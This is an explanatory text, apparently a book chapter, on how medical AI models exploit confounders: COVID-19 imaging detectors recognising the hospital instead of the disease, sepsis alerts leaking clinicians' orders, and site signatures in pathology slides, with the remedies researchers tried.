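If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, a model that recognizes only the source has a sensitivity, specificity and AUC of 1, so learning about the disease cannot improve its score. A network that looked only for signs of covid-19 would probably score lower, because some infected patients have normal X-rays. In the pooled pneumonia data from the NIH and Mount Sinai, recognizing the hospital gave an AUC of about 0.86, so a model could still improve by learning about the disease.

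Here, one source has only sick patients and the other only healthy ones, which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) describe as near worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The usual remedies fail too. A matched test set needs both sick and healthy patients from each source, and the prevalence correction described earlier for chest drains divides by the odds of disease within each group, which are infinite in one source and zero in the other.

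Another family of methods trains a network to discard any information that reveals the source. If this succeeds completely, the network's scores have the same distribution in both sources. Because one source contains all the covid-19 patients and the other all the patients without the disease, the scores then cannot distinguish the two groups, and the AUC falls to 0.5. A lung shadow caused by covid-19 also reveals the source, so the method discards it along with the lettering.

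Such a method cannot determine from the data alone which differences are medical. It needs outside information, such as negative X-rays taken at the hospitals that supplied the positive ones.

### Hiding the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni tested how easily a network could identify which dataset an image came from without seeing the disease. They took images from GitHub-COVID, the NIH, the children's set and CheXpert, and resized each to 360 pixels on its shorter side. They then covered the centre with a black square up to 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify the dataset from what remained.

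With the largest square, the AUC for telling GitHub-COVID images from NIH images was 0.93, and it was 0.99 against each of the other two collections. The researchers kept images uploaded by the same doctor together, as far as the records allowed, so the network could not memorize one hospital's style from the training images.

A second experiment was closer to the diagnostic task. Using images with the lungs still covered, the researchers trained the network to separate covid-19 images from two of the three negative collections, then tested it on new covid-19 images and the third collection. The AUC was 0.68 with the NIH images held out, 0.62 with CheXpert held out and 0.36 with the children's set held out. An AUC of 0.36 means the network usually gave the children higher covid-19 scores than it gave the covid-19 patients. It had apparently learned what NIH and CheXpert images look like and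 treated anything else as covid-19.

As with the covered skin images, this shows that the clues exist, but not how much a network relies on them when the lungs are also visible.

### Testing in a new hospital system

To measure that reliance, DeGrave and colleagues copied the approach of the published COVID-19 detectors, using the same 121-layer design as CheXNet. They built two datasets from four public collections.

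Dataset I combined 408 positive images from GitHub-COVID with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team had published both collections. However, the negative images came from one hospital and an earlier period, while the positive ones came from several hospitals. The study used only frontal images of upright patients and kept each patient's images in the same portion of the data.

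The networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from Dataset I but lost half their performance on Dataset II. If performance means the margin above chance, an AUC close to 1 would fall to about 0.75. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on held-out images from Dataset II and poorly on Dataset I, so taking both classes from one region did not solve the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues tested several explanations for the drop other than shortcuts:

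- The network might have been too complex. They tried a smaller network and a logistic regression, but the drop was no smaller.
- Training it to recognize 14 other findings at the same time might have interfered. Training it on covid-19 alone did not help.
- The two datasets might have defined the disease differently. Published images probably show visible pneumonia, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have clear lungs. The researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19, and the drop remained.

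They concluded that shortcuts were the best explanation. These checks do not rule out every alternative, because another hospital's image processing may also change how real signs of disease look. Their experiments on individual images provide stronger evidence.

### Markers and shoulders

The researchers first made saliency maps, which are heat maps of the regions said to influence a model's output. To make each map, they gradually changed many COVID-negative images into the X-ray being examined and added up how strongly each pixel affected the model's score along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows, image corners, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

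Next, they trained two generative networks, one to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the other to do the reverse. They also required an image converted there and back to match the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

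The COVID-19 detectors almost always classified the converted images as the new class, so they must have relied on features that the generators changed. This result does not show whether those features were the cloudy lungs, the markers, or both.

DeGrave and colleagues edited individual features of the X-rays. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the network's log odds (the logarithm of the odds of disease). For comparison, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times.

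In the pair they present, the negative image's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds of COVID-19 by about a million. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. Judging by the reported p-values, only four of the 1,000 random exchanges raised the negative image's score by more, and none lowered the positive image's score by as much. The disturbance from pasting in a patch is therefore very unlikely to explain the result.

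The second edit concerned posture. In the positive images, the patients' shoulders tended to reach the top of the picture. When the researchers moved a covid-negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, the log odds rose by 6.57, again more than with nearly all random patches. Like the photographs of moles with and without ink, these edits are direct evidence of reliance on a cue in particular images, but they do not measure how much of the overall AUC came from each cue.

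### Shortcuts that survive the move

Some of the performance that remained at the new hospitals may also have come from shortcuts. Shoulder position differed between positive and negative images in the same way in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would still benefit at the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, almost as easily at new hospitals as at the original ones.

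Staff usually X-ray standing patients from back to front, but X-ray patients who are too ill to stand from front to back. If COVID-19 patients are sicker than the comparison group, the direction of the X-ray predicts the COVID-19 label in many hospitals.

The evidence that the COVID-19 detectors relied on sex or view is weaker than the evidence that they relied on shoulder position. The researchers showed that sex and view can be predicted from images at new hospitals, but they didn't show that the detectors used either one. Their conclusion that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease is therefore plausible but not an exact measurement.

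### Removing the obvious differences

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, tried to remove as many confounders as they could before training. They avoided images from publications, used raw files where possible, and cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs. They compared COVID-19 with other kinds of pneumonia instead of healthy lungs, and read the radiology reports, where available, to confirm that the COVID-19 images showed signs of disease.

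A network trained on COVID-19 images from Hannover in Germany and pneumonia images from the NIH had an AUC of 1.00 on held-out images from those two sources. Its AUC was 0.38 on images from sources it had not seen. Ben Ahmed and colleagues consider the perfect score itself a warning sign, since no reader could be expected to distinguish the two kinds of pneumonia perfectly by looking at the lungs alone.

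For a second network, they took both classes from the Valencian collections that DeGrave and colleagues had used. Its AUC was 0.96 on seen sources and 0.63 on unseen ones. The researchers think it may have learned some real signs of covid-19, because it did better than chance on the unseen sources. That is possible, but the unseen test images also came from separate sources for each class. Differences between those sources could have raised or lowered the AUC, so neither 0.38 nor 0.63 is a reliable measure of diagnostic skill.

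The researchers then retrained the first network with 80 covid-19 images from Valencia and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert, and its accuracy on those two sources improved. They suggest the added images helped the network ignore source-specific features. However, each diagnosis in the new images again came from its own source, so the network could equally have learned a new shortcut. Heat maps did not show which explanation was right, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that the network uses medically relevant features.

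### CT scans

A CT scanner combines X-rays from many angles into a stack of cross-sections called slices. Several early studies found that CT detected COVID-19 more often than RT-PCR did, which made CT attractive for automated diagnosis.

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 18 papers that used deep learning to detect COVID-19 on CT scans, with AUCs from 0.70 to 1.00. Another eight used older methods based on measured image features and reported accuracies from 0.76 to 0.98. The studies used different patients and comparison diseases, so we cannot tell from these figures which method was best. Another 14 papers used CT to predict how ill a patient would become.

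Almost all of the deep learning models for CT first isolated the lungs. The isolated images still contain traces of the scanner, as cropped X-rays do, along with the effects of slice thickness. Public collections that contained compressed images instead of the original files lacked the technical metadata, so researchers could not check whether scanner settings differed between patients with and without COVID-19.

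Unlike a single X-ray, a CT scan contains many slices, and neighbouring slices look nearly identical. Only seven of the 18 papers analyzed whole scans, while the others treated slices or smaller patches as separate examples. If researchers randomly split slices rather than patients between the training and test sets, most test slices will have a close copy in the training data, and a network can score well by recognizing the patient. Roberts and colleagues therefore ask authors to explain how they kept each patient's images in the same set.

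Testing at other hospitals could expose this error, but judging by the review's references, only four of the 18 papers included such a test. There is also less direct evidence of shortcuts for CT than for X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues say that source and diagnosis were linked in the data of a multinational CT study, but they did not repeat their marker and shoulder experiments on CT scans.

### The systematic reviews

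Roberts and colleagues searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. Their search returned 2,212 papers, of which 415 appeared relevant from their titles and abstracts and 319 remained after full-text review. Only 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review (62 in the version published in 2021). Among the deep learning papers that failed this check, 61% did not properly explain how the final model was chosen.

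The reviewers concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. They rated 54 of the 61 papers at high risk of bias in at least one respect and the other seven at unclear risk. The most common problem was the choice of patients, which put 45 papers at high risk. Only 13 papers reported testing their models on external data, and in one of these the external dataset contained the model's training images.

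The reviewers based this conclusion on what the papers reported and did not run the models themselves. They found that nobody had given adequate grounds for using any of the models, but they did not prove that each one failed. The documentation check also excluded some papers in leading journals and some preprints that their authors might later have improved.

Wynants and colleagues ran a broader review of covid-19 prediction models and updated it as new studies appeared. It covered models based on any clinical data, including those that screened the general population or predicted how patients would fare. Roberts and colleagues followed its approach of rating the risk of bias, but focused on imaging and also checked documentation.

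The 2025 paper *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of usable COVID-19 models. The experiments on X-rays support this, although the reviewers also objected to small samples, missing details and inadequate testing.

### Training on hospital data

Studies with better datasets reported lower, more credible scores. Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, used X-rays of 250 patients with covid-19 and 250 without it, all from two hospitals in Lombardy, Italy. The AUC was 0.89 on held-out portions of these data and 0.81 on 110 patients who came to one of the hospitals a few days later.

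The AUC of 0.89 may still partly reflect a shortcut. At the second hospital, the negative patients came from the previous year, and most had been well enough to stand for a back-to-front X-ray. Of the 115 covid-19 patients, 87 had bedside front-to-back X-rays, compared with only 16 of the 115 negative patients. Classifying that hospital's patients by view alone would give an AUC of 0.81, the average of the sensitivity (0.757) and specificity (0.861).

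The later test avoided this, because all 110 patients had come to the emergency room with suspected COVID-19 and had bedside X-rays. The network detected 59 of the 74 infected patients, while two radiologists reading the same images without other information each detected 47. The network raised 7 false alarms among the 36 others, compared with 8 and 5 for the radiologists. The results are encouraging, but the test was small and took place at a hospital that had supplied training data.

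The largest comparison is *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (Harkness, Frangi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers retrained ten published model designs on 20,515 X-rays from hospitals across the UK's National Health Service. They excluded all Leeds images from the training data so that they could use images from a Leeds hospital trust as an external test, and they also tested the models on images from a hospital in Granada, Spain.

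| Test images | Number | AUC, weakest model | AUC, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the NHS database | 824 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Leeds | 11,204 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Granada | 852 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90 for these designs. Since the designs stayed largely the same, most of the difference probably comes from the data and the tests. The models kept their performance in Leeds, an improvement on the sharp drop seen with the early datasets. But at a threshold of 0.5, only about a third of the best model's positive predictions in Leeds were correct.

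The lower AUCs in Granada have more than one possible explanation. In the British data, an X-ray counted as positive if the patient had a positive swab from 14 days before to 28 days after it, while in the Spanish data the positive swab had to be within 24 hours of the X-ray. All the Granada images also used the back-to-front view and the same type of scanner, so the models could not benefit from differences in either.

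At the same threshold, the best model missed about 33% of severe cases in Granada, 70% of moderate ones and 94% of mild ones. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced more false alarms. The model also missed 99% of infected patients whose X-rays looked normal to radiologists. One would expect this from a model that depends on visible disease, and better training cannot overcome this limit because an infection that has not affected the lungs leaves nothing on an X-ray to detect.

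Shortcuts probably remained. In the training data, 83% of positive X-rays and 65% of negative ones used the front-to-back view. Predicting from the view alone would give an AUC of only 0.59, but the best model produced more false positives on front-to-back images. Saliency maps also highlighted tubes, heart monitor wires and lettering. Cropping the images to the lungs did not improve the results in Leeds, and the version of the best model that used cropped images produced even more false positives on front-to-back images.

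Harkness and colleagues' claim that the best models are comparable to radiologists is weak. It relies on earlier studies of different patients, and the paper gives the radiologists' AUC from one of those studies as 0.71 in one place and 0.78 in another. The researchers conclude that X-rays alone may not be enough to detect covid-19 and that the models could not compete with RT-PCR.

### Use in hospitals

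Few of these models seem to have affected patients. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School, where the researchers worked, DeGrave called clinical use of the models they had studied "rare or nonexistent", but noted that complete information was not available. Several hospitals appeared to have installed COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

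DeGrave said use was limited because doctors usually diagnosed covid-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals worried about liability if they relied on a little-tested system. According to *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, two European radiology societies also strongly advised against using chest X-rays as the first test for covid-19, whether or not software read them.

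## Sepsis alerts and other record-based models in use, from 2021

Few covid-19 imaging models reached patients, but by 2021 hundreds of American hospitals had installed the Epic Sepsis Model. Its maker, Epic Systems, also sells the software that many of those hospitals use for patient records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and about one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves survival, so a warning a few hours ahead could save lives if it comes before a doctor has recognized the problem.

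### How a sepsis alert works

A sepsis alert recalculates each patient's risk every 15 or 20 minutes from the latest entries in the record. These include vital signs such as temperature and heart rate, laboratory results and, in many models, the orders doctors place. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used logistic regression to produce a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

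The model's inputs included antibiotics. If a similar model gave antibiotics a weight of 1.5, receiving one would multiply a patient's predicted odds of sepsis by e^1.5, or about 4.5. A predicted risk of 3% would rise to 12% although nothing in the patient's body had changed. The increase would reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection. A blood culture, which tests a blood sample for bacteria, usually reflects the same suspicion. Both inputs can cause label leakage, in which input data reveal the outcome because staff recorded the data after they suspected or knew the outcome.

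The table follows an invented patient whose score is her percentage risk.

| Time | Event | Highest score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | She arrives with a fever | 2 |
| 13:45 | Her heart rate rises | 3 |
| 14:00 | A doctor orders a blood culture | 3 |
| 14:30 | A nurse gives an antibiotic | 3 |
| 14:45 | The program recalculates her risk | 12 |
| 17:00 | Her condition meets the definition of sepsis | 12 |
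| 22:00 | She is in intensive care | 40 |

With a threshold of 6, the alert goes off at 14:45, 45 minutes after the doctor ordered the culture. An evaluation that compares the alert only with the time she meets the definition would still count it as a correct warning, more than two hours early.

The AUC for the same model and patients also depends on which scores the evaluation includes. Suppose four patients without sepsis have highest scores of 1, 2, 5 and 20. If the evaluation includes every score until discharge, the patient with sepsis outranks all four and the AUC is 1. If it includes only scores from before she met the definition of sepsis, her highest score is 12, she outranks three of them and the AUC is 0.75. If it stops at the blood culture, her highest score is 3, she outranks two and the AUC is 0.5.

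### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical center. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

At a threshold of 6, the model generated alerts for 6,971 hospitalized patients, or 18%. It missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, for a sensitivity of 33%, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 843 patients it flagged correctly, 183 had received no antibiotics before sepsis began or in the three hours after, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 flagged patients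 for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

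The model could have helped the 183 patients. The argument about the threshold is weaker, because 6 is within Epic's recommended range and a higher threshold would have missed more patients with sepsis. Changing the threshold also cannot improve the AUC.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two AUCs. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's view, Epic had trained the model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognize, and when. A model can do well at that task by detecting the first signs of a clinician's response.

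### Accuracy before treatment

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to respond. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the same medical center, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate (a blood test that can show organs are short of oxygen) as signs of a response. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

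The researchers calculated the AUC from each patient's highest score before a cut-off. Except in the first row, they also excluded scores generated after the patient met the definition.

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before an order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
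| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before an order for a blood culture or lactate test | 0.49 |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 |

At the last cut-off, the model flagged only 20% of patients with sepsis, and 95% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. Doctors' actions probably contributed to the 2021 study's result of 0.63 too. According to the university's article, that figure excludes scores that came after a clinician had intervened, but it nearly matches the 0.62 here, which still includes many such scores.

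Label leakage explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. An earlier cut-off also leaves less information. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the definition. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's fell by 0.15, so as a rough estimate, reliance on doctors' orders accounts for the other 0.06.

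Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered both results. A patient who stays for days without sepsis has hundreds of scores, any of which could be high by chance, while a patient whose doctor orders a lactate test two hours after arrival has only a few. This could explain why the AUC fell slightly below chance, to 0.47, and it means that this figure is not a pure measure of how well the model detects early illness.

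A study at another hospital system also found that the model was slow. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) compared the model with three simple clinical scores in 60,507 admissions. At a threshold of 8, the model had higher balanced accuracy than the scores, but it took longer to reach its threshold than two of them.

### The revised model

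Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Its label is Sepsis-3, a definition that requires suspected infection and worsening organ function. In hospital records, researchers usually count an infection as suspected if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had adapted it to local data. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. When the researchers excluded scores generated after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. This is good evidence that it relies much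 less on those orders than the first version did.

Most alerts were still false. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour, before a blood count is available. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

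The results at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, are less clear. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 visits without showing its scores to clinicians. Its AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition behind a national quality measure and 0.85 for one that public health officials use. The model's inputs still included medications given to the patient. Excluding scores generated after clinicians ordered a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics made little or no difference.

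However, excluding scores after the first lactate order reduced the Sepsis-3 AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, but Dutta and colleagues report no significant degradation before clinical recognition. Another of their measures, which rises when more of the flagged patients have sepsis, improved from 0.24 to 0.38. One possible explanation is that this analysis covered mainly patients who had a lactate test, a sicker group in which sepsis is more common and harder to distinguish from other illness. If so, the drop in AUC would not be comparable with the one Kamran and colleagues found, though it is still too large to dismiss without checking.

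Results also depend on how often an evaluation counts each patient. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalizations in another Boston-area system. With one score per hospitalization, the AUC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for every true one. That score was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else, so the method left out any earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis.

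Tuttle and colleagues then checked the model at every hour of each stay to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. These figures are closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts would experience. Other studies that counted individual predictions found AUCs of 0.75 or more for locally trained versions, so the 0.62 may not apply to hospitals that adapt the model.

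A warning that comes before a patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition can also be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. They would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. At one of the four health systems in the 2026 validation, the typical correct alert came only 1.9 hours before the patient met it.

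### Predicting outcomes from hospital charges

Sepsis models mix measurements of the patient with records of what doctors did. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model could perform using almost only records of what doctors did. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using charges from the first day in hospital and basic details about the patient and provider. The charges listed items such as an X-ray, a heart monitor or an aspirin tablet, but no test results or vital signs.

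The researchers compared their networks with published models that used full medical records, including notes and laboratory results.

| Outcome | AUC, first-day charges | AUC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of at least a week | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is loose because the full-record models used data from different patients at two hospitals. The charge data were also at a disadvantage when patients arrived late in the day. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., the first day contained only half an hour of charges, while the other models had a full 24 hours of records.

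Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders". The results show that orders and charges contain enough information for a high AUC, but not that the full-record models got their accuracy from them, since those models could have used test results instead. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the full-record models without the orders, or test predictions made before the orders were placed, as Kamran and colleagues did for sepsis.

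The study is more useful as a benchmark. If a developer claims that a model detects something doctors have not noticed, that model should at least outperform one that uses only data on what doctors ordered.

### Diagnosis codes and clinical notes

Hospitals usually assign billing codes at or after discharge, but a research database may attach them to the whole stay without recording the entry time. A model that predicts death from the first day's data could then use a code for septic shock assigned a week later. It would do well on held-out patients and at any other hospital with the same database design, but in live use the code would not exist when the model made its prediction.

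Billing codes can also distort the label, as in Epic's first model, because hospitals and departments bill differently. The Michigan researchers used codes for part of their sepsis definition in 2021, but only if the patient also had abnormal vital signs or test results and organ damage within six hours of one another. They used these measurements to set the time of onset, which a discharge code cannot show.

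Records of treatment are harder to classify. *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU*, a 2026 study, trained models on data from the first 24 hours in intensive care to predict later sepsis, and the best had an AUC of 0.881. The researchers acknowledge that mechanical ventilation and drugs to raise blood pressure could be early predictors of sepsis or consequences of an illness that had already begun. They report that the models still performed well without these variables. Leaving out such variables is a simple check that other developers could copy.

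Clinical notes may leak even more information about the diagnosis than orders do. Dutta and colleagues cite recent sepsis models, including one from 2025, that use language models to extract information from notes, and they give a doctor's suspicion of infection as an example. They expect this to improve performance, and it might, but a note that reads "possible sepsis, start antibiotics" already names the condition the model is meant to predict. A fair test of early warning would have to exclude scores from after the first note that mentions a suspected infection, as well as those from after the first order.

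### How alerts change the data

Once doctors act on a model's alerts, its predictions affect the records that researchers later use to test it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that treating a patient in response to a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome and so change the label. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If doctors treat them all and prevent 10 cases, only 20 alerts are recorded as correct, so the share of correct alerts appears to fall from 30% to 20%.

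Retraining on these records would make the problem worse. The new model would learn that patients with the same early signs often do well and would give them lower scores, much as the pneumonia models learned to treat asthma as protective.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A dehydrated patient may have failing kidneys but no infection. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics just in case, the patient can meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the false alarm is counted as a correct prediction.

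The four health systems in the 2026 validation were using the new model's alerts during the test, which could have inflated the results. Wong and colleagues argue that the effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. The stable rate is only partial evidence for this, because cases prevented by the alerts could offset extra sepsis labels prompted by them. The two Boston-area studies provide stronger evidence, because clinicians never saw the scores. Their AUCs of 0.89 and 0.86, with one score per visit, are within the range at the four health systems.

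The same problem affects studies of whether alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after an alert based on the first Epic model was introduced. That study identified sepsis from billing codes. If 20 of a hospital's 100 sepsis patients die, the death rate is 20%. If greater awareness then leads staff to code another 50 patients with mild sepsis, one of whom dies, the rate falls to 14% although nobody's treatment has improved. A trial that assigns alerts at random and counts deaths among all patients would avoid this problem.

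### When clinicians' actions are useful inputs

A doctor who orders a blood culture has usually examined the patient and noticed something the vital signs do not show. A hospital with stable routines has no reason to ignore such orders when it forecasts how many intensive care beds it will need tomorrow.

Orders can also be useful to someone other than the doctor who placed them. A rapid response nurse covering several wards may not know which patients the doctors are worried about, and a score based partly on orders could help the nurse find those patients. Sometimes a simple rule would be enough, such as a reminder when a patient has had no antibiotic three hours after a culture was taken.

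The case for including orders is weakest when the alert goes to the doctor who placed them, because the alert then mostly repeats that doctor's suspicion. Even then, a strict cut-off may understate the model's usefulness. Lactate was the first of the four orders in 47% of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied, and a doctor who orders it may still be undecided about sepsis. An alert at that point could settle the question, but only if it uses information other than the order.

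Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how such an alert could instead mislead a doctor. The doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test and rules the condition out when the result is normal, but the model still gives a high risk because the test was ordered. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out what the model has detected, those orders may raise the score again.

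## Hospital signatures in pathology slides, from 2021

Pathology slides, like X-rays, carry traces of the hospital throughout the image, because the laboratory's methods affect colour and texture. Pathologists diagnose nearly all cancers by examining stained tissue, and researchers now train neural networks on scans of the same slides. Some networks classify or grade tumours, as pathologists do. Others predict mutations or survival, which pathologists usually cannot judge by eye, so it would be harder to detect that a network was relying on traces of the hospital instead.

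### From tissue to image

Laboratory staff preserve the tissue by freezing it or by fixing it in formalin and embedding it in wax. They cut it into very thin sections, mount these on glass and stain them, usually with two dyes. Hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin turns most other structures pink. A scanner then produces an image so large that researchers generally divide it into small squares, called tiles or patches.

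Every step in making a digital slide can leave a trace of the laboratory. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, explain that freezing and formalin produce different artifacts. Colours depend on the stain's formula and how long the tissue is exposed to it. Scanners differ in calibration, resolution and magnification, and file compression adds distortions. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review, also lists the thickness of the tissue section.

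### Recognizing the hospital

Howard and colleagues studied over 3,000 patients with one of six kinds of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 slide images with clinical and genetic data. For each cancer, they trained a network to identify which hospital had submitted the tissue. On held-out patients, the average AUC ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer.

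Hospitals also treat different patients, so a network might recognize a hospital by its patients' tumours. To check this, the researchers trained another network on clinical data, such as age and tumour stage, instead of images. Its AUC averaged only 0.623. Because clinical data describe a tumour's appearance only crudely, the researchers also ran a simulation with breast cancer slides from a single hospital. They chose 23 of 69 patients and trained a network to distinguish those patients from the rest. When they digitally shifted the colours of all 23 patients' slides by at most 5%, the AUC was 1.00, so a slight difference in staining is enough for near-perfect identification.

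A network trained to classify cancers can also learn to pick up hospital information. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) examined 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on everyday images identified the institution with 70% accuracy, compared with more than 86% for features from a network of the same design trained to classify TCGA cancers.

### What colour normalization removed

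The usual remedy is stain normalization, in which software adjusts the colours of each slide to reduce differences between laboratories. Howard and colleagues tried two standard methods, named after Macenko and Reinhard, and two ways of converting slides to grey. Networks could still identify the hospital with an average AUC above 0.85 for every cancer and every method.

Normalization reduced some differences between hospitals in pixel colour, such as the average amount of red. It had little effect on differences in texture, meaning how each pixel relates to its neighbours. Standardizing texture too might make the hospital harder to identify, but Howard and colleagues warn that texture is closely tied to tumour biology.

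### Keeping each hospital's patients together

In cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into groups called folds, train a model on all but one fold and test it on the one left out. They repeat this until every fold has served as the test set. If they ignore hospitals when they divide the patients, most hospitals supply both training and test patients, and a model can score higher by recognizing the hospitals.

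Howard and colleagues instead placed all of a hospital's patients in the same fold, a method they call preserved-site cross-validation. Assigning whole hospitals at random could leave one fold with hardly any patients who have the mutation or other feature of interest, so they used an optimization program to balance the folds. In the invented example below, six hospitals contribute 20 patients each.

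| Hospital | With mutation | Without mutation | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 18 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| E | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| F | 6 | 14 | 3 |

Of the 120 patients, 42 have the mutation and 78 do not, so a perfectly balanced fold would contain 14 with it and 26 without it. The program chooses the assignment of hospitals that minimizes

error = sum over all folds and both groups of (actual number − ideal number)²

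The assignment in the table has an error of 0. Pairing A with C and B with D would put 21 mutations in one fold and 7 in another, giving an error of 4 × 7² = 196. There are only 15 ways to pair six hospitals, few enough to check by hand, but a large collection needs the program.

Suppose a model detects only the hospital. In ordinary cross-validation, it learns that 60% of hospital A's patients have the mutation, compared with 10% of hospital B's. Ranking patients by their hospital's mutation rate gives an AUC of about 0.70. If all of a hospital's patients are kept in the same fold, the model is tested on hospitals that weren't in its training data and should do no better than chance.

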